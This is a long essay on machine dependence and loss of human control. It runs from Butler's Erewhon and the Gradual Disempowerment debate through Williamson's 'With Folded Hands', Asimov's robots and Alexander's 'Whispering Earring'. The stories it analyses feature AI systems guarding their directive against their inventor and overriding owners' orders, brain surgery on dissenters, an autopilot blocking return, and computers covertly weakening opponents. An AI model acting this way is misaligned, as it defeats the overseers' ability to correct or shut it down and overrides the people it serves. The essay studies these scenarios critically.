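The civil war over the treatise is said to kill half of the Erewhonians. The anti-machinists use all the latest weapons and invent several new ones, since they can't go without machines while the other side has them. They win and destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they choose after long argument over a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, which narrowly fails to be spared.

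"The Book of the Machines" accepts that machines have made people what they are, down to how they think and feel, and proposes getting rid only of those that people can spare. So the Erewhonians go only part of the way back, destroying the inventions of the previous 271 years, and they suffer terribly in doing it. They can keep to their decision because mountains cut them off from countries with steam engines. That protection fails once the narrator gets home and asks investors to fund a gunboat and a scheme to ship Erewhonians to the sugar plantations of Queensland, supposedly for the good of their souls.

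A second Erewhonian writer had opposed the destruction. He argued that machines are limbs we keep outside our bodies, so a man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm. Butler had tried out this view himself in another letter to *The Press* in 1865, two years after his call for war. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* recounts that in this letter machines extend the human body and help people to develop. On this view, asking whether we serve our machines is like asking whether we serve our legs. The Erewhonian writer's one fear was that machines would protect the weak from competition until the human body withered away.

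His argument accepts that people can't give up machines but denies that this is a misfortune, which is a reasonable reply to Butler's letter. The comparison between machines and limbs works best for the spade, and gets worse the further the machine is from the body and the more people share it. The owner of a power station can cut off a town's electricity or raise its price, while nobody else has that kind of control over a person's forearm.

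### An invented town

In advising people to act early, Butler assumes that at some point it becomes too late. Suppose a town hands its water, heating and food supply over to a machine. The townspeople's manual competence starts at a score of 100 and, without practice, falls by 20% a year. They need a score of 50 to survive a stoppage. After *t* years the score is 100 × 0.8^*t*, which is 80 after one year, 64 after two, 51 after three and 41 after four. The town would barely survive a stoppage after three years and would not survive one after four, though nobody living there would notice anything happen in between.

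If regular practice halves the loss to 10% a year, the score is 53 after six years and 48 after seven, so the town crosses the line in year seven. Practice delays the crossing by more than three years but doesn't prevent it, because anything that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year eventually falls below 50. To prevent it, practice has to add points back. If the town loses 20% a year but regains 12 points a year through drills, its score drifts down towards 60 and stays there, since 20% of 60 is 12. If it regains only 8 points a year, its score drifts towards 40 and crosses the line, so it needs at least 10 to avoid crossing.

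The model leaves out a good deal. Its single score doesn't distinguish a town with too few gardeners from one with plenty of gardeners and nobody who can mend a pump. Real skills probably don't fade at a constant rate, and some children never learn them. Neighbouring towns could send help, unless they rely on the same machine. The score a town needs can also rise. If the population doubles because the machine feeds people so well, the town may need 80 rather than 50. A town whose drills had held it steady at 60 would then fall short without having forgotten anything more, much as Butler feared with steam. The model also leaves out how likely a stoppage is and what the town gains in the meantime.

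More importantly, the town crosses the line well before it becomes too late to stop the machine at all. At 41, the town would not survive if the machine stopped tomorrow. But while it is still running, the townspeople could spend five years relearning what they have forgotten and then switch it off. That becomes impossible only when nobody is left who can teach them, or when they can't spare the time or no longer see the point. Butler's population argument is similarly limited to a sudden withdrawal of steam power. It is much weaker against a withdrawal spread over a century, during which families could get smaller.

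### Turing, Joy and Kaczynski

Alan Turing brought Butler's conclusion to computing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk written in about 1951 for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, he considered what would follow if machines could think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

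Turing kept Butler's ending, in which machines take control, but changed the reason for it. Much of Butler's argument applies even to a steam engine with no intelligence, because people would still come to depend on it. Turing's machines take control because they become cleverer than us, whether or not we depend on them. But their cleverness also makes dependence more tempting, since it gives people a good reason to hand over their decisions as well as their work.

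Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted this argument in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for *Wired* in April 2000. He had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned only when he turned the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and injured many more, including a friend of Joy's. Joy had no sympathy for him but thought the reasoning deserved an answer, and he was right that an argument doesn't become invalid because a murderer makes it.

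In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones. Nobody deliberately hands over power, and the machines don't seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complicated for people to make, and nobody can turn the machines off because doing so "would amount to suicide". Butler described the same steps, but with shovelling coal where Kaczynski has decision-making. Kaczynski also described an alternative in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everybody else.

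Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. This should require far less sacrifice than what the Erewhonians did, since nobody depends on a machine that hasn't been built. But as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), people don't know what harm a technology will do while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. A country that gives up a line of research also can't be sure that its rivals will do the same.

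### Gradual disempowerment

Butler never explained why the machines' needs should diverge from ours. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers an explanation that needs no sudden takeover. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people both because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because they need people to make them work. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has a motive to keep them alive and fairly content even if it cares nothing for them. As AI takes over human labour and thinking, that motive weakens. Butler's machines treat us well only until they can reproduce on their own, but on this account the good treatment can end once firms and ministries can do without staff.

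Competition keeps the process going, because an organisation that waits for slow human decisions falls behind one that doesn't. As human skill earns less, people invest less in acquiring it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, raises the possibility that teams of people and AI could produce work that no longer reflects human values and still outcompete people working alone.

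Voters can ordinarily restrain a market, and a change in public opinion can restrain a government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these corrections weaken together, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which also shape the economy. They conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. Their argument for irreversibility relies most on competition, with lost skill and changed wants making the problem worse.

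The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but remained "very far from convinced". He asked when humans were ever in control. An individual has always been nearly powerless if the rest of society unites against them, but societies rarely unite like that, and he saw no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to do so either. He thought lasting checks and balances were far more likely.

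The point about collusion seems irrelevant. Tractors replaced horses without any collusion, because farmers were competing with each other, and more rivalry between AI systems could put more pressure on everyone to stop relying on humans, who are slower. Cowen's question about control is harder to answer. If people never really steered their culture or economy, they stand to lose only the good luck of being needed by them. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that, but it makes the past sound less like self-government.

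Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, objects that people who lose their wages may still own capital. Income from AI would go to its owners, and governments could tax it. The likely result is then extreme inequality, as in Kaczynski's alternative, while the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies keep their power. If their AI advisers were truthful, these leaders would learn of any threat to their position in time to coordinate against it. One might reply that formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king doesn't set taxes. But English kings knew they were losing power, since it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

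Butler thought that gradual change would go unnoticed, but Davidson thinks it would give people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help, so there is less need to work on it now. Which of them is right depends on what stops people from going back. Time helps a town that has to relearn how to mend pumps. It helps rival firms less, because even if they all see the problem, they still need an agreement that none of them will break. And it may not help at all if people's wants are changing, because, as *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues, they would judge the change by the preferences it had altered.

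Davidson then built the strongest version of the scenario he could and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that version, people who distrust AI use it less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks every year, and nobody needs to persuade them to stop resisting. Eager users adopt beliefs that justify their use. Even so, he thinks that handing decisions to AI that really shares our aims could be a very good outcome, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. If he is right, having no way back would matter much less.

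Jedlička objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. He points out that the feedback in them only makes things worse, whereas new machinery has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

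His examples show that the transition would be difficult, but not that people could reverse it, since the machine-breakers lost. He also expects that people whose jobs depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it, which would make turning back even harder. The uneven spread of AI is probably the better objection, because a region that adopts it slowly keeps skills and institutions that other places could later copy, provided that competition doesn't ruin the region first.

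### Stories in which people do go back

In *WALL-E*, directed by Andrew Stanton, people left the ruined Earth on a cruise meant to last five years and are still aboard seven hundred years later. They ride in hovering chairs with screens in front of their faces, drink their meals through straws, and have grown so fat and weak-boned that they can hardly stand. A probe brings back a seedling from Earth, which should trigger the ship's return, but the autopilot refuses because its makers long ago gave it a secret order never to go home. The captain gets to his feet, staggers to the controls and switches it off. After they land, he teaches the children about planting, and drawings over the closing credits show farms and towns growing.

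Andrew Stanton's *WALL-E* includes most of the causes of irreversibility, but each in a mild form. The passengers have lost their skills, but the ship's computer can tell the captain what farming is. The Earth has begun to recover by itself. No rival ship would gain if this one went home. The autopilot blocks the return, but the captain can reach its off switch even though he can barely walk. The passengers' wants have also hardly changed. When a woman's screen goes dark, she notices that the ship has a swimming pool and is delighted. Viewers can enjoy the film and still suspect that seven centuries would have done more damage.

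It is also unclear how far the passengers return to life without machines. The robots land with them and help to dig. The passengers have given up the cruise and the chairs but kept many other machines, so they are perhaps less dependent on machines but still rely on them. This resembles the Erewhonians' compromise, though without a civil war, and it may be the most anyone should hope for.

In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), the machine itself ends the people's dependence on it. As *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* summarises the story, a machine on a distant planet meets every need of a human-like people, who lose their intelligence and their ability to look after themselves and begin to treat it as a god. It decides that its presence is harming them and leaves so that they can learn to live on their own. Campbell thus gets around the problem of changed wants, because the people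 never have to want to give the machine up, but this also means that the machine makes their last important decision for them.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a war of almost a century in which people destroyed all computers and thinking robots. Its name is often read as a nod to Samuel Butler. The war's chief commandment, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind," survives. An old woman of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful sisterhood, tells the young hero, Paul Atreides, that people once handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this let other people with machines enslave them.

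The Jihad dealt with competition by making the ban a religious law for everybody, which is harder to achieve than isolation behind a mountain range. It also forced people to recover lost skills. They trained "Mentats", people who do the work of computers, and schools of other specialists. On the narrow question of whether people can give up thinking machines, Herbert's answer is that they can.

But they came to depend on something else. The pilots who steer ships between the stars rely on spice, a drug that lets them glimpse the future and choose a safe course. It comes from a single planet, and anyone who has taken enough of it dies if they stop. At the end of the novel, Paul threatens to destroy the supply for ever, and the pilots' guild gives in.

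## Protection that overrules the people protected

The Erewhonians, the passengers in *WALL-E* and Herbert's rebels all got rid of machines they could still reach. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), the inventor of a race of robots wants to change them but can't get near the controls. He built them to protect people, and they regard anyone who wants to alter them as a danger.

### The story

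The novelette appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* (July 1947), and Moskowitz (1965) reprinted it in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers and owes money to the bank. Walking home, he finds a new shop on a lot that was empty the week before. Small black robots called humanoids run it without human staff, under the slogan "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". One of them offers him a free trial with no payment down and says it is time to discuss closing his business.

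Underhill's business collapses almost at once. A salesman rings to resign because his new humanoid says he needn't work any more. A customer wants her money back on an android even though it does everything the guarantee promised. The humanoids ask Underhill to sign over his property in return for their full service, and he refuses. The bank calls in his loans, and when he goes back to plead for more time, he finds humanoids at the cashiers' windows. The humanoids file for his bankruptcy, and the judges and lawyers already have humanoid assistants. Within days a bulldozer is pushing in the walls of his agency.

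Meanwhile his wife, Aurora, has accepted the free trial. The humanoid cooks, does her hair, gives their daughter Gay her music lessons and begins rebuilding the house. The new doors have no knobs, because people no longer need to open doors. Then the humanoids take away Aurora's stove and knives, her sewing needles, the car, her sweets and finally her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. They also take her son Frank's football, skates and pocketknife. He runs away, and a humanoid brings him back. Gay gives up her violin by choice, because however hard she practises she will never play as well as the humanoids do.

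The only place the humanoids don't enter is the shabby apartment over the garage, where Aurora has installed a sick old lodger named Sledge. He tells Underhill that he invented them. On the planet Wing IV, he had published a theory that made possible a beam that could split heavy atoms at a distance, even the silver in people's pockets. The war that followed killed almost everything on the planet. Sledge, guilty and disgusted with people, built robots that nobody could use for war and put them under a single brain, the Central, that nobody could tamper with. He believed he had ended war, crime and poverty until a stranger got through the defences and tried to shoot him. The humanoids operated on the man's brain, and when Sledge next saw him, he was grinning in bed and whispering that he liked them. Sledge went to see what the man had hated, found people sitting idle in splendid houses, and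 tried to change the robots' instructions. They overpowered him and exiled him.

Sledge is building a device on the kitchen table to set off the seas of Wing IV, 109 light-years away, and destroy the Central. Underhill makes parts for it on a small lathe that they rescue from his old workshop. When Sledge fires the beam, Underhill watches the humanoids building a cupola across the alley to see whether they stop. They keep working because the Central has a shield, which the humanoids developed from the screen that the would-be assassin wore. The humanoids have known about the device all along and let the two men finish it because they wanted the energy source.

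Sledge collapses. A humanoid stands by without helping because Sledge long ago exempted himself from their care, and he has to give up the exemption to get treatment. The next day he is cheerful, with bandages on the back of his head. The humanoids say they removed a tumour that made him imagine he had invented them, and Sledge says that whoever did invent them did a wonderful job. On the drive home, a humanoid asks Underhill whether he is unwell. Underhill says he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation, and folds his hands on his knees.

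### Serve, obey, guard

The "serve" clause of the humanoids' slogan, the Prime Directive, is enough to ruin Gay's music and Underhill's business without any prohibition, though it looks like the most harmless clause. The service also pleases people. The salesman who no longer has to work sounds quite content, and Williamson never returns to him. Sledge calls the idleness he found on Wing IV worse than war and death, even though he survived the war himself, and Williamson gives no voice to anyone with an unaltered brain who might disagree.

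The humanoids obey only some orders. One refuses to fetch a doctor for Sledge because of the exemption, but agrees when Underhill tells it to call the doctor for himself. When he orders one out of his house, it replies that his wife has accepted the trial and that it can leave only if she requests it. Later Aurora, in tears, asks whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids, and the one beside her answers that it exists to serve all men forever. Her earlier power to send it away has apparently lapsed without anyone telling her.

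The humanoids' instruction to "guard" people overrides their instruction to "obey" them because Williamson sets no minimum for what counts as harm. The humanoids refuse to supply wooden blocks because the blocks are hard and might splinter, and they take Aurora's sweets on the grounds that the slightest excess weight shortens life expectancy. Almost everything people want to do carries some risk, so the humanoids can override almost any order. *Astounding* ran a tagline above the story in which only the duty to protect is destructive: "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!"

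The slogan doesn't mention happiness, but Sledge designed the humanoids to ensure people's safety and happiness, and they describe their own job in those words. He had a good reason, since robots that cared only about bodies could keep people alive in misery. But the humanoids can also operate on brains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Underhill's tools carry 5 units of expected injury and that losing them causes him 8 units of misery. Robots that counted only injury would take the tools. Robots that also counted misery, but couldn't alter him, would give the tools back, because 8 is more than 5. The humanoids can instead take the tools and surgically remove the misery, which brings the total close to zero. So counting unhappiness as harm might have restrained them if they had been unable to alter the unhappy person.

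The humanoids protect their directive from change partly because Sledge, who feared that other people would tamper with it, built the Central to do so. They would probably have protected it anyway, since they would see a weaker directive as exposing everyone on every world to harm. Stoddard (2006) similarly notes in *Perfect Servants* that Sledge never told the humanoids to preserve themselves, but they can't guard anybody if they no longer exist. For the same reason, they honor Sledge's exemption from interference only while he is harmless, and set it aside when he reaches for the relays.

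The humanoids also have a better case for stopping Sledge's beam than Williamson seems to notice. Sledge expects the beam to stop every humanoid instantly. By then they are driving the cars and doing the surgery on many worlds, and people live in houses whose doors and taps only a humanoid can work. Stopping them all would be Butler's sudden withdrawal of steam, carried out in a second. Sledge has spent nearly fifty years planning to switch the humanoids off, and he never mentions what would happen afterward.

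### Asimov's Three Laws

Isaac Asimov had already given fictional robots much the same duties. He first stated his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* notes that John W. Campbell, who edited both men at *Astounding*, helped formulate them. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second makes it obey orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third makes it protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

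Asimov thus states openly that protection outranks obedience, whereas people have to discover this for themselves with Williamson's slogan. A customer who reads "serve and obey, and guard" on a shop sign might well assume that obeying comes first. But stating the ranking openly doesn't give people any more freedom, because protection still comes first and Asimov doesn't define harm either. In his story "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear.

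Stoddard thinks the two sets of rules rest on the same assumptions and the writers' politics explain the difference in outcome. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the computers that plan the world economy make small errors, and an official finds that the losses fall on businessmen who oppose the computers. The computers are quietly weakening their opponents for the good of humanity, and Asimov presents this as good news. Like Underhill, the businessmen are not consulted, though they lose less than he does.

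Asimov's robots mostly leave people's hobbies alone because he writes about imminent harm, such as a person in danger a few yards away. The wording of the First Law doesn't limit them to such cases. A robot that applied its inaction clause as strictly as the humanoids apply theirs would have to take away people's kitchen knives.

### Mill and the lathe

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others", though it may warn, argue and plead with people who are endangering only themselves. He excluded children from this rule. He also thought it acceptable to pull a man back from an unsafe bridge when there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

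By this standard, some of what the humanoids do is acceptable. When Underhill drives through a red light in a temper, a humanoid stops him and asks him to drive safely, as any police officer might. Taking Frank's slingshot is no worse than what many parents do. Mill thought that even a ruined competitor had no right to complain if the winner used no force or fraud, although he was not considering a winner that also worked in the banks and courts. The clear violations are the operations and the confiscation of Aurora's needles, sweets and novels, which endangered nobody else.

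Underhill's lathe shows how the answers differ when the user and the purpose change.

| Use of the lathe | The humanoids' directive | Asimov's Three Laws | Mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underhill turns parts for a model ship | Remove it | Remove it if a small risk of injury counts as harm | Warn him and leave it |
| Frank, aged ten, uses it alone | Remove it | Stop him | An adult may stop him |
| Underhill makes a part for Sledge's weapon | Stop him, unless the result is useful | Stop him if people would come to harm | Stop him if other people would come to harm |

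In the first case the humanoids pile the lathe in a corner for disposal. In the third they let Underhill run it day after day, at some risk to his fingers, because the weapon would give them a better power supply. So they can tolerate a risk to someone's hands when they see enough benefit in it, but they don't count the pleasure of making a model ship as enough.

One of Mill's reasons for his principle was that people usually know their own circumstances and interests better than anyone else does. This is a weak defence against the humanoids, which share one enormous memory, never sleep, and know the odds of an accident far better than Underhill does. They may or may not know what is worth risking an accident for, but an objection based on Mill should not rely on their ignorance.

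Mill's other reason still holds. He thought that people develop judgement by using it, as they develop muscles. He imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange men and women for them, because it matters what kind of people do these things as well as whether the things get done. The music in the house is probably better after Gay stops playing the violin, so her case fits this argument better than it fits the harm principle.

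### The atomic bomb and a protected child

Williamson told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb was beginning to haunt people. It grew out of a feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might have disastrous results. He also reread a fragment he had abandoned, about an astronaut whose robot companion could survive heat, cold and radiation that would kill the man, and it made him feel how inferior people are to machines in many ways. The theme in his notes was that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

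The bomb appears in the story almost undisguised, as Sledge's beam. Sledge built the humanoids to make up for the beam, but they became a second disaster. His obsession with making them tamper-proof is easier to understand given that he had seen what people did with a discovery anyone could use.

Much later, Williamson traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where adults tried to keep him away from every hazard. They frustrated him, but he couldn't hate them because he loved them. That may be why so much of the story is about needles, sweets and skates rather than things a government might ban.

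Other readers have interpreted the story politically. Stoddard compares the loss of Underhill's business to the socialist programme of expropriation, and the Libertarian Futurist Society gave the story its Hall of Fame award in 2018. The details only partly support this reading. The humanoids arrive with a glossy brochure and a free trial, and they put competitors out of business by giving away toys, which resembles a company building a monopoly at least as much. Williamson may have disliked the political reading, though his opinion wouldn't settle what the story means. In a comment under Galaxy Press's *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*, a retired army officer who knew him recalls proposing it and getting the shocked reply, "That's not it at all", but this is one man's memory of an old conversation.

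Williamson returned to the humanoids in the novel *The Humanoids* (1949), where hidden rebels resist them. The rebels' psychic powers give them something to do when their hands are idle. The main character, a scientist named Clay Forester, fights the humanoids and loses, and by the end he accepts them. Kirkus Reviews finds that the novel puts "a more hopeful complexion on matters". Stoddard leaves open whether Williamson means this acceptance seriously or as grim irony, like the ending of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

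The hopeful reading has some support, because the novel, unlike the story, offers people a new field of achievement. But Forester approves of the humanoids only after a treatment that has altered his mind. Sledge was also happy when he praised them from his hospital bed, so a reader who dismissed his praise needs a reason other than happiness to trust Forester's.

### Would better wording help?

Williamson shows one protective rule going wrong, and it doesn't follow that all of them must. The fault could lie in the drafting of this single rule. Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021) draws roughly that moral, that reducing an artificial intelligence to one binding statement is a very bad idea. If so, the story is close to a tale of a wish granted too literally, and the remedy is to draft more carefully. This reading is only partly right, because the obvious repairs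 have drawbacks, and several would bring back something that Sledge was trying to prevent.

If Sledge had put obedience above protection, the humanoid would have left when Underhill told it to, unless Aurora told it to stay, so Sledge would also have had to decide whose order counts. More seriously, obedient humanoids would have suited the politicians and military adventurers he had already met, who wanted robots that would follow any order so that they could loot other planets.

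A natural compromise is to make the humanoids obey except when somebody else would get hurt, which is roughly Mill's harm principle. Aurora would get back her novels, needles and sweets. She might not get back the car, because once a perfect driver is available, any human driver puts other people at unnecessary risk. If a desperate man prepared to kill himself, the humanoids could only try to talk him out of it. Some people would accept that, and others would find it monstrous.

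The humanoids could deal with the wooden blocks by ignoring any risk below a certain threshold, but someone would have to choose the threshold and decide what it applies to. If a daily outing carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the chance of dying on one of them over fifty years, or about 18,250 outings, is about 17%. A threshold applied to each outing would allow them all, while one applied to a whole life might forbid the habit, and neither way of counting is obviously correct.

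Removing unhappiness from the definition of harm would save the novels and take away the humanoids' motive for operating on people who complain, but it would also leave them no reason to care how miserable their precautions made anyone. A flat ban on altering brains without consent seems better, and most people would want one, but it would need a further rule about what counts as consent and another for patients who arrive unconscious. The humanoids did ask Sledge whether he wished to accept their total service, but he was on the floor, barely able to breathe, when he whispered, "I do."

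Sledge had his own rewording in mind when he went into the tower. He wanted people to be free to work, play, risk their lives if they pleased and take the consequences. This is the most attractive of the repairs and the hardest to turn into an instruction, because the humanoids would have to weigh freedom against safety, and the result would depend on how much weight they gave each. If they gave freedom too much, they would do nothing about the next Wing IV. The rewording wouldn't help Gay either, because she was always free to play.

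Keeping the directive's wording but allowing people to revise it later would probably have helped most. Sledge couldn't have foreseen every mistake, and he discovered this one only when he investigated why a man had tried to shoot him. If he had been able to change the relays then, the bad wording might have made only one planet miserable, and only for some years. But he had locked the directive because a military adventurer could have changed it too. He might have required a large number of people to agree to any change. Two Rivers would then have had to vote, and on the first evening, with her hair done and dinner on the table, Aurora would certainly have voted to keep the humanoids. By the time she wanted them gone, people depended on them even to open doors, which would have made it hard to argue for switching them off.

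## Advice that is always right

Williamson's humanoids take away Aurora's needles whether she agrees or not, while the earring in Scott Alexander's "The Whispering Earring" only gives advice, which its wearer is free to ignore. Alexander, a psychiatrist, posted the story on his blog on 3 October 2012 under the title *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*. Nobody in it uses force and nothing breaks down, so a reader who thinks something has gone wrong has to find fault with good advice.

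### The story

The earring is a small topaz tetrahedron on a gold wire, lying under a heap of gold in the treasure-vaults of Til Iosophrang. When someone puts it on, it whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer keeps it on, it never repeats that suggestion. After that it offers advice whenever the wearer has a decision to make, and the advice is always right.

The earring in Alexander's story is always right in the sense that its advice is better than what the wearer would have come up with alone. The advice isn't always the best possible, and it won't necessarily make the wearer King. The earring has no aims of its own. It tells people what will make them happiest, even if that means doing their work badly and spending the rest of the day in bed with vague sexual fantasies.

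The Book of Dark Waves gives the histories of 274 previous wearers. None of them regretted following the earring's advice, and all who disobeyed it regretted doing so. At first the earring speaks only about major decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. As it gets to know its wearer, it moves on to bedtimes and recommends breakfasts that turn out to be exactly what the wearer wanted without knowing it. Eventually it switches to its own language of rapid hisses and clicks, each of which stands for a muscle movement, such as contracting the biceps by about 35% or pronouncing the letter p. With practice the muscles obey the clicks by reflex. Nothing changes after that, and the wearer usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family.

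A visitor named Kadmi Rachumion investigates and confirms that the earring's first suggestion was always to take it off. He also questions the Priests of Beauty, who prepare dead wearers for burial. They eventually admit that the wearers' neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of our reasoning and planning, had wasted away, while the lower parts that handle reflexes had grown enormous. Kadmi then cuts a hole in his own earlobe, puts the earring on and talks to it for two hours in three languages. Alexander never reveals what it told him. Kadmi takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest part of the vaults.

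The story closes with a commentary by Niderion-nomai, who thinks our foolishness is fortunate because without it our small amount of freedom would go to waste. He says this is why a holy book forbids taking the shortest path between two points. The commentary is obscure, and Alexander's title suggests that he meant it to be. Perhaps the idea is that someone who always saw the best option would always take it, and so would have no use for the freedom to do anything else.

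### Why it says to take it off

If the earring is always right, its first piece of advice must be right too. Yet the people who ignored that advice went on to have enviable lives. According to the records, everyone who disobeyed the earring regretted it, which is also puzzling because every long-term wearer began by disobeying it.

One commenter under Alexander's post thought the crucial question was whether the earring helps people to grow. Its advice only has to be better than what the wearer would have decided alone, and that standard drops as the wearer gets out of practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a young woman's decisions score 50 out of 100 and would improve by 3 points a year as she learned from her mistakes, while the earring's advice always scores 70. Without the earring she would reach 71 in seven years and might go on improving. With it she stays at 70 while her own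 judgement sinks to 40 and then 30, so the advice is always better than what she would have decided alone, and by that standard it is never wrong. On these numbers she should have taken the earring off at the start. But this explanation requires her to be an unusually good learner, since few people who make all their own decisions end up as successful as Alexander's wearers.

Alternatively, "better for you" could cover more than happiness. The earring could then know that life without it would be less happy but better, though this fits badly with Alexander's statement that the earring always tells people what will make them happiest.

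A third explanation is that nobody is left to enjoy the success. A commenter suggested that the earring turns its wearer into a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Alexander replied that he couldn't rule this out but wouldn't expect it.

On a kinder reading, the earring warns people because it knows that some of them would count what follows as a kind of death. A device this clever could easily have lied, so the warning is decent evidence that it means no harm. But it is a poor warning, since the earring gives it once, in eight words, and never mentions the brain. Whether someone who ignores it has validly consented is a separate problem.

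The records are less impressive than they look. There is only one earring, so it would take more than 8,000 years for 274 people to wear it for thirty years each. Either Til Iosophrang is extremely old or many of them wore it only briefly. Kadmi also takes testimony from "all living wearers" at a time when the High Priest of Joy has the earring, so these people must have taken it off and survived, which suggests that wearers can give it up, at least early on. If a wearer who never took it off reported no regrets in the last stage, the earring would have dictated that report letter by letter.

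### The argument against following it

Within a few days Alexander posted a follow-up explaining what he had meant. A reader quoted it years later in a Hacker News discussion, which the website frontpage reproduces. Alexander said the story was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself". He denied that he was warning against technology that isn't truly part of you, which he called a kind of dystopianism he dislikes. On this account the earring stands for one's own mind, improved until it never makes a mistake. This reading fits the closing commentary well but hardly explains the brains. Another reader in the discussion objected that somebody who always chose well by thinking would presumably have an overdeveloped neocortex. The same reader pointed out that Alexander had begun the follow-up by admitting that the parable hadn't worked.

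Most readers take the story to be about handing over one's judgement, and the argument they find in it goes roughly as follows:

1. The earring's advice is always better than what the wearer would have decided alone.
2. So a sensible wearer follows it every time.
3. Someone who follows advice every time stops deliberating.
4. A life without one's own deliberation lacks something that good results do not replace.
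5. So the earring costs its wearers something that its good results do not replace.

The usual reasons for thinking for oneself are that real advisers make mistakes and have interests of their own. Alexander removes both by stipulating that the earring's advice is always right, so a reader who still objects to the earring must have some other reason.

The second step is too quick. One commenter proposed wearing the earring for a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever recommended something he could see no plausible reason for. Or suppose that someone uses an AI chatbot as a diary and a coach. She finishes jobs she has put off for years because the chatbot suggests a small first step and tells her when she has done enough for the day. She asks its opinion of two job offers but makes the choice herself, and she won't let it write her essays. Roughly, she lets it decide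 how she gets started, but decides for herself what is worth starting. That seems a sensible line, but Alexander's wearers cross it without noticing because the earring moves gradually from large decisions to small ones. She may not know which side of it she is on either, since a coach can teach people to manage alone but can also make them dependent on it.

The third premise depends on how the adviser gives its advice. The earring always begins with "Better for you if you" and, as far as we learn, never gives a reason. Without reasons to weigh, disagree with, and learn from, Alexander's wearers can only comply or refuse, and refusing always goes badly. Once the earring is dictating muscle movements, even reasons couldn't help, because nobody can deliberate about each contraction of the biceps.

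Nearly all the disagreement is over the fourth premise. Its defenders usually appeal to games. A commenter under Alexander's post wrote that he could play better chess by asking a computer for every move, but this would be boring, or cheating, or both. A grandmaster who copied the computer's moves would win more games but would be playing hardly any chess. In the Hacker News discussion, someone made the same point about a voice that dictates the letters of a crossword, since people do crosswords to solve them and could always look up the answers.

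These examples are persuasive about chess and crosswords, which people take up for the sake of the effort, but few people choose a pension for that reason. An earring that knew what made its wearer happy would surely give no advice during a crossword. So a reader could accept the point about games and conclude only that a good adviser should leave people the decisions they enjoy.

A better defence starts from people's incompatible wants. One reader asked whether he was the man who loves cake or the man who wants to be in shape, and thought the earring would soon go insane trying to serve both. Perhaps it could avoid this by working out which life would be happier, but it would then have decided what sort of man he was going to be. People often make that decision by deliberating, just as they deliberate about the means to an end. A person who gives up deliberation therefore loses part of the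 capacity to form aims, which is the first part of agency. This won't persuade anyone who thinks only happiness matters, but most people seem to care at least a little about having had a say in who they become.

Some early readers thought that Alexander had made things too easy for himself, because an earring that rots your brain is obviously villainous and should be left alone. One of them proposed a subtler device, "Consequence Glasses", which change how things seem to the wearer. Hucksters look like hucksters, salad tastes amazing, and anyone pitching you a bad career move has an annoying voice. A knob sets the strength from 0 to 1, and at 0.1 the glasses only make your worst temptations a little less appealing. Wearers still look, compare and choose, so the third premise is false for them and the argument fails. Yet with the knob at 1, they might live much the same lives as wearers of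 the earring. Anyone who still dislikes the glasses must care about something besides deliberation, perhaps about perceiving things as they really are. The commenter worried that you could find out whether to wear the glasses only by putting them on and looking in a mirror.

### Whether the wearer survives

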